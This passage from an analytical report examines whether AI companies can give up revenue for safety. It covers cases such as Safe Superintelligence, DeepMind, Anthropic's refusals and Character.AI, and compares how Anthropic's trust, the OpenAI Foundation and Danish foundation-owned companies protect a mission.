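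Gross, SSI's first chief executive, left after a year. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, but SSI declined. Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* (2025) reported that Meta then hired Gross to lead its AI products division. Meta also gained a stake in his venture capital business, according to Calcalist's *I expect miracles*. SSI lost one of its three founders despite a $32 billion valuation and a clear mission. But investors were mainly backing Sutskever, who took over as chief executive. The company has since grown to more than 50 employees.

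SSI's restraint may be ending. By late August 2026 it had published no research in two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), but Gavin Baker, whose fund owns part of SSI, had said that the company would release its first model that month. Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. A release would not prove that he had given in to them, because he may have had his own reasons for it. He had told Patel that he had come to see more value in letting people encounter powerful AI gradually.

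### Companies that work only on science and engineering

Science-only companies sell things, or plan to. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created in 2021 out of DeepMind's work on proteins, designs drugs. In January 2024 the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion later, about 97 percent of the possible revenue, if its work reached agreed milestones. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, hoped to have a drug in clinical trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. Isomorphic raised its first outside money, $600 million, in March 2025.

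Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September 2025 to build laboratories in which robots test materials that AI proposes. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials research at DeepMind. The New York Times reported that more than 20 researchers left Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind and other companies to join them, and that many gave up tens of millions of dollars or more. They received shares in a young company that might become very valuable, so they were not simply accepting lower pay. But their moves show that general-purpose labs are not the only companies that can attract good researchers.

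The biotechnology investor Flagship Pioneering started Lila Sciences, which also combines AI with automated laboratories. Lila had raised $550 million by October 2025 and was valued at more than $1.3 billion.

Together these three companies had raised about $1.45 billion by the end of 2025, a little over 1 percent of the $126.8 billion that Anthropic has raised by PitchBook's count. Even if their total has since grown tenfold, it would be about 11 percent of Anthropic's.

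Project Prometheus is much larger. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started it with $6.2 billion, some of it his own, to build AI for engineering and manufacturing computers, cars and spacecraft. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that it was close to raising another $10 billion at a valuation of $38 billion. That is higher than SSI's valuation in 2025, so a narrow market does not always mean a small valuation. But few founders can put in billions of their own money before seeking other investors.

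These companies differ in how much they depend on general-purpose models. Isomorphic's main tools predict the shapes of molecules and how they bind to one another. A model trained on molecules is unlikely to contain a model of people, so Isomorphic comes closest to what Hubinger called STEM AI. Periodic's founders have described taking language models and training them further on physics and chemistry, using experimental results as the reward. Such a company still relies on models that learned from human writing. If it builds on models trained by others, it saves a great deal of money, but it would be in trouble if general-purpose labs stopped releasing models it could build on.

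None of these companies has started making assistants for the public, though Lila covers several sciences and plans to let other companies use its software and laboratories. They are also very young and, more importantly, never had a general-purpose business to give up. Most of their founders chose science because they thought it was important and would be profitable. Their funding shows that investors will back a narrow AI company, but not how investors would treat a large one that narrowed its business.

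### DeepMind's turn from science to products

DeepMind moved from research to products. Google bought the London company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board and a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. For the next nine years DeepMind worked mainly on research, although some of its work went into Google's products. Its research included AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go.

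Google could afford this because its money came from search advertising. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Few independent companies could have survived such losses, but relying on Alphabet left DeepMind with a single funder that it could not replace.

Its founders knew this was a weakness. They spent years negotiating for more independence, including the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported. The founders had little to bargain with, since Google already owned the company and paid its bills.

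OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google came to see AI assistants as a threat to its search business. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to build general-purpose models faster. The team behind the Gemini app, Google's assistant, joined the merged lab in 2024. Hassabis has since said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more work like AlphaFold. He stayed to run the merged lab, and Isomorphic continues part of that scientific work.

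Publishing also became harder at DeepMind. In addition to the six-month embargo on some papers, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that the lab had become less willing to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. One researcher told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back such a paper. If that is right, Google's commercial interests affected both what DeepMind built and what outsiders could learn about the safety and ability of its models.

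The military promise did not last either. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. By contrast, about nine in ten OpenAI employees had threatened to leave in 2023, when they had jobs available elsewhere.

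DeepMind's case suggests that a rich owner can let a company give up revenue for years, but mainly while the owner's business is safe. Isomorphic now has outside investors as well as Alphabet, so it depends less on one company than DeepMind did. However, those investors will also want a return.

### Advertising

Sam Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI in 2024, but the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and has since pushed hard to expand them. According to a headline on the page of The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?*, OpenAI was hiring from Meta and cutting its advertising prices.

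In the same month, Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It did not rule out changing this policy, but said it would explain any change. The promise had lasted ten months by December 2026.

The two companies faced very different temptations. Business contracts supply about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to a Huxiu profile published in September. OpenAI has more than a billion free users who cost it money. Anthropic's refusal probably costs it around 0.1 percent of its revenue, by the rough estimate given earlier, and no investor is known to have objected. Anthropic would find it harder to refuse if it gained hundreds of millions of free users while its business sales slowed.

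### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American military looked much more dangerous. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense. The department used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

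Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted Anthropic to let his department use its models for "any lawful purpose". On 24 February 2026 he gave the company until that Friday to agree, or he would cancel its contract and declare it a "supply-chain risk", so that no company doing business with the department could use its models (Fortune, 2026). Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more control over Claude. Amodei replied that the supply-chain and Defense Production Act threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the second that Claude was essential to national security (Fortune, 2026).

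Anthropic did not give in. President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, and Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. The $200 million contract was small, at about 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised first-quarter revenue even if the company would have earned all of it in one year. Hegseth's broader threat could have cost far more, because many large companies sell something to the military. If it had driven away customers worth 10 percent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, investors would have lost $38 billion, or 190 times the value of the contract. Refusing a customer can therefore cost a company much more than the lost contract if that customer can punish the company's other customers.

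The designation was narrower than the threat. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He also said Anthropic would challenge it in court. By the end of May, investors had valued the company at $965 billion, two and a half times its valuation before the dispute.

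Some investors still complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives about serious threats to the company, including this one, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. One investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive. But they had little power to stop him while Anthropic was growing so quickly that other investors wanted to buy in.

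It is hard to tell how much Anthropic suffered because of the two limits and how much because of its bad relations with the government. Emails released in court suggest that the disagreement really was about limits on how the military could use Claude, according to Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026). But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*, points out that Anthropic had not courted Trump or hired someone close to him, as other technology companies had. A company with the same limits and better connections might have suffered less.

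Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon and said its contract ruled out similar uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics, resigned over the agreement. Anthropic's refusal caused no known resignations and probably helped its reputation among researchers. According to the Huxiu profile, 44 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and 9 moved the other way, but the profile does not show how many of them cared about military contracts.

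### How much revenue Anthropic has given up

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In a statement that Anthropic published during the Pentagon dispute, he said the company had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure does not include advertising or the Pentagon contract.

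Anthropic announced that policy in September 2025, when its annualised revenue was roughly $5 billion. If the figure means $300 million to $500 million a year, Anthropic gave up 6 to 10 percent of its revenue, a much larger share than it lost by refusing advertising or the Pentagon's terms. But its annualised revenue grew by about $4 billion in the next four months, so it replaced the loss in about two weeks, whereas the same decision would have hurt a company with flat sales for years. Anthropic's valuation roughly doubled between September and February.

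Anthropic also had motives other than safety. Amodei presented the policy as a defence of America's lead in AI, and it protected Anthropic commercially, because a Chinese lab with access to Claude could use its answers to train a competing model.

Anthropic has found it harder to keep out other customers who break its rules. By its own estimate, they brought in several times as much revenue in the first nine months of 2026 as Amodei says it gave up in China. Much of that revenue may have come from customers Anthropic identified only later. The comparison is still useful because a company can announce a restriction long before it can fully enforce it.

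### Keeping the strongest models for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, then its strongest model, only to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Criminals could have used the same ability to break into computers. Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for everyone else. If a request looked dangerous, Fable passed it to an older, weaker model. This let Anthropic sell most of Mythos's abilities while withholding the ones that worried it most.

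Anthropic kept growing while it restricted Mythos. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, and Mythos was closed to most customers for nearly all of that time. Anthropic might have grown faster with an open release. But it was short of compute and might not have been able to serve a large new model to everybody, in which case part of the restraint lost it no revenue.

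About a week after the release, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut down access to both. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon had alerted the government, according to Masnick. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, thus helped to stop its sales. Amazon's motives are not known, and it also sells its own AI models. The episode was not restraint by Anthropic, but it gave the company a commercial reason to be more careful, since a government can stop sales much more suddenly than a cautious company would.

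By November Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable. At the end of that month it announced its training delay and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic has held back new models more than once in a year, but each time it kept selling older ones.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with doing good things at substantial cost but still considers its safety culture inadequate. All of these decisions are consistent with that judgement. They show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money, but the sums were small compared with its growth, and the decisions are little evidence of whether its models are safe enough.

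### Character.AI and companion chatbots

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many users treated them as friends or romantic partners. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. The decision was only partly voluntary, since families had sued over the deaths of teenagers who had used the service, and two senators had just proposed a law to ban AI companions for minors.

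Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban took effect, Futurism reported. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid was about 97 percent below the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023.

The ban is unlikely to be the main cause, though it may have contributed. The company said minors were less than 10 percent of its users, so if they brought in as much revenue per person as adults, the ban cost it less than a tenth of sales. The loss could have been larger if teenagers spent more time on the service or attracted older friends, or smaller if few paid. Character.AI also had other serious problems. Its founders and many of its researchers had left for Google in 2024, it faced expensive lawsuits, and larger companies offered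 chatbots that could play similar characters.

The ban on new chats may also have come too late to help, because it could not undo earlier harm or end the lawsuits over it. A company that had kept minors out from the start would have grown more slowly, but might have avoided some of the harm and lawsuits. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, so this part of the restriction remains even though the company is no longer independent.

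Larger companies have given up companion revenue more easily. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, said in October 2025 that Microsoft would not offer erotic chatbots. OpenAI announced the same month that it would allow erotica for adults, but postponed it several times. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from employees and investors. The investors apparently thought the product would hurt OpenAI's reputation more than its sales were worth. Investors may therefore press a company towards restraint when a product would bring in little revenue and could badly embarrass the company.

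### Which kinds of restraint found investors

| Company | What it gave up | Money | Staff | Did the restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | All sales before superintelligence | Raised $7–12bn | Lost its first chief executive to Meta, grew to over 50 | For at least two years, with a first model expected in August 2026 |
| Isomorphic, Periodic and Lila | Nothing, since they began with science | Raised $0.3–0.6bn each by the end of 2025 | Periodic hired more than 20 people from larger labs and other companies | So far, but they are young |
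| DeepMind | Most product work, and military uses | Alphabet covered its losses | Nearly 200 protested against military contracts | About nine years for product work |
| Anthropic, advertising | Perhaps 0.1% of revenue | No visible loss | No known effect | Since February 2026 |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | A $200m contract | Valuation rose from $380bn to $965bn in three months | No known departures | It refused to give in |
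| Anthropic, Chinese-linked firms | Several hundred million dollars | Valuation doubled in five months | No known effect | Since September 2025 |
| Character.AI | Open-ended chat for minors | Went bankrupt within a year | Founders had already left | Until the sale |

Anthropic's valuation rose mainly because its revenue did, and Character.AI's fell for several reasons, so the valuations in the table do not measure how investors judged each decision.

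SSI is the best evidence that investors will pay for restraint, but SSI had only postponed its revenue, and they were paying for what it would earn later. Suppose a successful SSI would be worth $2 trillion, about as much as Anthropic was at the start of December. A 1.6 percent chance of success would then justify a $32 billion valuation, before accounting for the wait and dilution. An investor can believe SSI has that chance without caring about safety. A company that promised never to sell to most customers would have to persuade investors that its remaining market could become just as valuable, as Project Prometheus has tried to do with engineering.

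These cases are also a poor guide for other companies because their founders are famous. Sutskever helped start modern deep learning, Fedus helped create ChatGPT, Hassabis has a Nobel Prize and Bezos is a billionaire. Suppose 50 teams proposed to sell nothing until they had solved a hard problem, and only one had a founder famous enough to raise billions. Newspapers would write only about that one, so a list of known cases would suggest that such teams always raise the money, when only 2 percent did.

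The size of the sacrifice matters even more. Anthropic's largest known sacrifice was perhaps 6 to 10 percent of its revenue, and Character.AI's ban affected less than 10 percent of its users. Becoming a science-only company would cost Anthropic far more, even if it kept all its coding products. No company in the table has closed an established main business for the sake of safety, so nobody yet knows whether investors would stay with one that did.

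## Legal structures meant to protect a mission

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and each has a separate body that chooses directors to protect its mission. This control is mission-locked, meaning it is legally tied to a purpose and hard to redirect to profit. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* who could say no if profit and safety conflicted. The answer depends on who elects the directors, who can sue them, and who can rewrite the rules.

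### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary company registered in Delaware, as most large American companies are, can lose in court if they openly put something else ahead of their shareholders' financial interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. They had adopted a takeover defence because they feared that eBay, which owned 28 percent of the company, would one day make it more commercial. The judge struck down the defence because he did not accept that a for-profit company could have a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. But he did not order Craigslist to charge for its advertisements. Courts rarely overrule everyday business decisions, so directors of an ordinary company can usually refuse a product line if they can give some business reason for refusing.

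Directors of a public benefit corporation don't need a business reason to give up revenue. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the named benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

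The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so the duty allows directors to give up revenue but rarely requires it. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board would probably pass this test whether it closed a profitable product because it was dangerous or kept selling it to pay for safety research.

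Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 2 December, $2 million was about 17,900 shares, and many of its employees own far more than that. So an employee who thought the board had ignored the mission could sue, but a customer or a member of the public could not. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, writing that the legal form lets directors consider other people's interests but does not make directors accountable to those people.

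A Delaware public benefit corporation can easily drop that status. Since 2020, it has needed only an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and a majority of the voting shares approves. While it keeps the status, it must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic (2026) has gone beyond this legal requirement by promising a public report every year, with closing comments from its trustees, though such reports can only embarrass a board and don't let readers overrule it.

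Delaware courts have decided very few cases about the balancing duty. Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation when it listed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), so its shareholders may test the duty in court.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought the legal form was not enough. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trustees elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Without that approval, the trustees would have only three directors of their own choosing, short of a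 majority.

Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Anthropic (2026) adds that they own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The trust has five places, and the four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks meant for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. They can certainly question a chief executive, but none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they may depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

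The founders control the other three seats. Their jointly owned company holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, however many shares Anthropic sells later. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on this power. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, they must cast the votes in the same proportions as the public shareholders. The share also disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would gain power as the founders left.

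Outside investors have little formal power over either group. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they can decide a vote only when the founders disagree. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the listing, by Zinner's account, but their shares carry no general vote. An activist fund that bought every share on the market could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

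### The dispute over the trust's power

Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026) reports that the trust can override the company on safety and security, and can delay or stop the release of a model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also says the trust can stop company decisions. Neither account names a rule that gives the trust this power, and the prospectus suggests that it does not have it. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic explicitly says its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

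According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter as it stood before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This would give the trustees time to ask the directors to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, and the new directors could stop the transfer. This takes longer than a veto, and a company can release a model in an afternoon, possibly before the new directors are in place.

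Tangermann quotes three people on Anthropic's trust. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, told The Verge that he did not have "strong hopes" for the trust after the listing, because trustees cannot make daily decisions. A former Anthropic employee doubted that it had any meaningful power. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, saw the trust and the founders as the company's real governors, and said the public must decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests. She said the real constraint on them is "the fact that Anthropic needs money".

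Lipton and Chaudhry disagree less than it seems. Like shareholders of a large company who can replace its board, the trustees have power even though they don't make daily decisions. They choose directors who can dismiss the chief executive, so their power matters most in a crisis that lasts for weeks. But they have not always used it promptly. One of their seats on the board fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to loops. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie among the six remaining directors.

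When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, large supermajorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and the majority they needed rose as the trust gained power, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company, and groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could also go to court to enforce the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. That criticism was fair at the time, but Anthropic has since published the trust agreement as an exhibit to its October filing.

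Dissolving the trust now requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The shareholder vote would be redundant if the founders' own 50.1 percent counted towards it. Mowshowitz interprets the rule to mean that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees, whose Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School similarly told NPR that founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees in a fight over whether to hold back an advanced model for more tests.

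That alliance is quite plausible, since both groups own a great deal of stock and the trustees own none. Getting all seven founders to agree would still be hard, because any one of them could save the trust by siding with the trustees. If each founder independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to dissolve the trust, all seven would agree only 48 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, they would all agree 21 percent of the time. The true chance could be much higher, because the founders have worked together for years and would talk to one another before deciding.

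Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thinks someone needs to be able to remove the people who guard a company's mission. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper in which Fried and Idan Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because, before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Fried expected this "kill switch" to make trustees more moderate. The new rule gives this power to people inside the company. Outside investors have lost most of their protection against reckless trustees. The trust is now much safer from investors who want more profit, but the founders decide how safe it is from them.

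### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring still controls it and is now called the OpenAI Foundation. In the restructuring, it received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 percent. Sales of new shares dilute both stakes, but the Foundation can appoint and replace every director regardless of how much of the company it owns.

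The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, a direct power that Anthropic's trustees seem to lack. Under promises OpenAI made in 2025 to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, its directors may not weigh a model's danger against its profit, which directors of other public benefit corporations may do. The two attorneys general can enforce these promises, so someone outside the company has a legal right to complain.

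OpenAI's rules are stronger than Anthropic's on paper, but Fried doubts that they will work better in practice. Gioino reports that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fried argues that Altman chose the current board. People who have just approved a product as company directors are unlikely to reject it as Foundation directors. The chair of the safety committee is an important exception, because Delaware's agreement keeps that person off the company's board. Fried also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for changes if the structure makes a stock market listing difficult.

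The Foundation also has an interest in growth, because its charitable budget comes from its stake in OpenAI. A decision that halved OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation tens of billions of dollars, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing from a similar fall in Anthropic's value.

| Question | Public benefit corporation with no guardian | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | Shareholders | The trust elects four, the founders' share decides three | The Foundation elects all of them |
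| Who can stop a release? | Managers and directors | Managers and directors, whom trustees can only partly replace | Managers, directors and the Foundation's safety committee |
| Who can sue over the mission? | Shareholders with 2%, or with $2m of shares if the company is listed | Shareholders with $2m of shares | Shareholders with 2%, and two attorneys general through their agreements |
| Who can remove the protection? | The board and a majority of voting shares | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | The Foundation, with notice to the attorneys general |

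### Companies whose missions gave way

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, went public in 2015 as a certified B Corp, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The label has no legal force, and Etsy was a conventional Delaware company with ordinary shares. By the spring of 2017 its costs were growing quickly and its shares traded well below their initial price. A hedge fund called black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2 percent of the company, publicly demanded changes. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and cut jobs. It cut more in June, after larger private equity investors had bought shares. The two rounds eliminated over a fifth of Etsy's staff.

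B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its B Corp label. Etsy let the label lapse at the end of the year instead. It had never adopted a legal protection for its mission, so there was none to overcome. By then its share price had roughly doubled since May, which made the investors' case look strong.

In June 2020, 99 percent of voting shareholders in the French food company Danone approved its new status as an *entreprise à mission*, a company with social and environmental goals in its articles and a committee to monitor them. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told them that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's responsibility is to increase its profits. Nine months later the board removed him. Danone's shares had fallen by about a quarter in 2020 while its rivals did better, and two investment firms,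 Bluebell and Artisan, which owned about 3 percent of Danone, had campaigned against him.

The two investors complained about Danone's weak sales and Faber's leadership. Neither asked the company to drop its mission status, and it kept that status after he left. His removal shows that a legal mission doesn't protect the person who carries it out if ordinary shareholders elect the board and are losing money, but it doesn't show that investors punish a mission as such. Anthropic's founders and trustees could ignore a fund with a 3 percent stake, and so could the OpenAI Foundation.

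Ben & Jerry's shows the risk of having a mission's guardians who are hard to remove. Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors protect its social mission. The directors chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company that sold their ice cream in Israel, and Unilever faced boycotts, lawsuits and the withdrawal of nearly $1 billion by American state pension funds. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth over six months, though an unpopular bid for another company's health products added to the fall in January 2022.

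Unilever then gave the Israeli business permanent rights to the brand, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter compare this with OpenAI in 2023, when directors who distrusted Altman dismissed him and lost their own seats. In both cases the directors had the right to decide, but other people controlled the money or staff they needed to make the decision last.

### Why foundation-owned companies have lasted

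Charitable foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of its company but has about 77 percent of the votes, because one class of shares carries ten times as many votes as the other. Nobody can take over the company without the foundation's consent, and the foundation's own rules forbid it to sell the shares with the extra votes.

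Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for three decades. He and his colleagues found that about 60 percent of those in Denmark survived for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of other Danish companies. If the risk were the same every year, 1.3 percent of the foundation-owned companies would disappear annually, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) also found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less and replaced their managers less often.

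The financial results of foundation-owned companies do not seem to suffer. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared listed Danish companies and found that those with foundation owners did no worse on share returns, accounting profits or valuation. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, studied 113 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008 and found better performance where the foundation kept some distance from the managers, for instance by having different people on the foundation and company boards. By that measure, the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a weakness commercially as well as in oversight.

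The survival figures probably overstate what foundations achieve. Founders tend to give their company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so foundations seldom receive weak companies. A healthy company can also disappear through a takeover, but not if its owner refuses to sell. Still, a gap of 50 percentage points is large enough that some of it may be a real effect of foundation ownership.

Several things helped these companies last. Many could invest their own profits, so they rarely needed outside money. A Danish public authority supervises the foundations and must approve important changes to their charters. Perhaps most important for this comparison, the companies' missions seldom conflicted with their sales. The Novo Nordisk Foundation wants its company to sell medicines for diabetes and obesity. When Novo Nordisk fell behind an American rival in 2025 and lost more than half its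 market value, the foundation used its votes to replace the chairman and most of the independent directors, because it wanted faster change. These companies are good evidence that mission-locked control can last for generations, but they provide very little evidence that a company can survive giving up its main product.

A lab can copy the votes more easily than the finances. If a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the foundation keeps a majority as long as it owns more than

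1 / (1 + 10)

of the company, or 9.1 percent. In the earlier example, company B sold 28.6 percent of itself in every funding round. A foundation that owned all of B at the start would still have 9.5 percent after seven rounds and would lose its majority in the eighth. Company A, which sold 7.4 percent each time, could go through 31 rounds. Anthropic's special shares avoid even this limit, since new stock never dilutes them.

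Carlsberg, one such company, suddenly needed a lot of capital in 2007, when it was preparing to buy much of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. Its foundation's charter required the foundation to own at least 51 percent of the shares. The foundation changed the rule to require only a quarter of the shares and 51 percent of the votes, which let Carlsberg raise the money while the foundation kept control. But Carlsberg needed the money for one exceptional purchase, and it could repay investors from an old and profitable business. A frontier lab may need a larger sum every year, so even a foundation that keeps every vote could have to consider, before each decision, whether investors will keep funding the lab.

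### A vote to close the largest business

Suppose some of a lab's directors conclude that its general-purpose assistant is doing serious harm and propose discontinuing the product. It earns 60 percent of the lab's revenue, and they have no buyer for it.

At Anthropic the proposal would go to the seven directors. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote when a company sells substantially all its assets, but not when it stops selling a product, so the public shareholders would not get a vote. If the trust's four directors voted for closure and the other three voted against, the proposal would normally pass. Fried and Reiter note that before the listing, certain decisions needed more than a simple majority of Anthropic's board. If closing a business were one of them, four votes would not be enough.

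The vacancy also matters because, with only three trust directors in place, the vote could tie at three to three, and the chief executive would then decide under the pre-listing charter. He is a founder, so he would be deciding whether to close a business that supplies most of the value of his own shares.

Suppose the proposal passes by four votes to three. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue, but the directors would have a good defence if they had studied the harm, considered the cost to shareholders and recorded their reasons. The founders could not remove the trust's directors. They could try to dissolve the trust, but all seven of them would have to agree, and they would also have to win the other vote. If they succeeded, they could presumably use their share to elect the whole board, which would reverse the decision. The trustees could replace any of their own directors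 who changed sides. Each group would have an incentive to act before the other, and customers would be leaving in the meantime.

If the founders wanted closure and the trust's directors opposed it, the proposal would fail by three votes to four. The trust can therefore block restraint as well as impose it. Its trustees have no shares to protect, but they might believe that the company needs the revenue to stay at the frontier.

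At OpenAI, a majority of the company's directors could approve the closure. Microsoft and the other investors could not replace them, since only the Foundation can. If the directors gave safety as their reason, their promise to the attorneys general would require them to ignore the lost profit, and a shareholder who sued over the loss would have a weak case. If they thought the assistant was safe but bad for society, for instance because it made people lonely, the ordinary balancing duty would probably apply and require them to consider the lost profit.

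If OpenAI's directors voted against giving up revenue, the Foundation could replace them with people who would vote for it. But the Foundation's board consists mostly of the same people, so they would have to remove themselves from the company's board. The safety committee could act alone against a new model it considered dangerous, but it is less clear that it could withdraw a whole line of business it had already allowed. The attorneys general could ask whether the Foundation was neglecting its mission, but the agreements don't give them the right to choose OpenAI's products.

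### What happens after the vote

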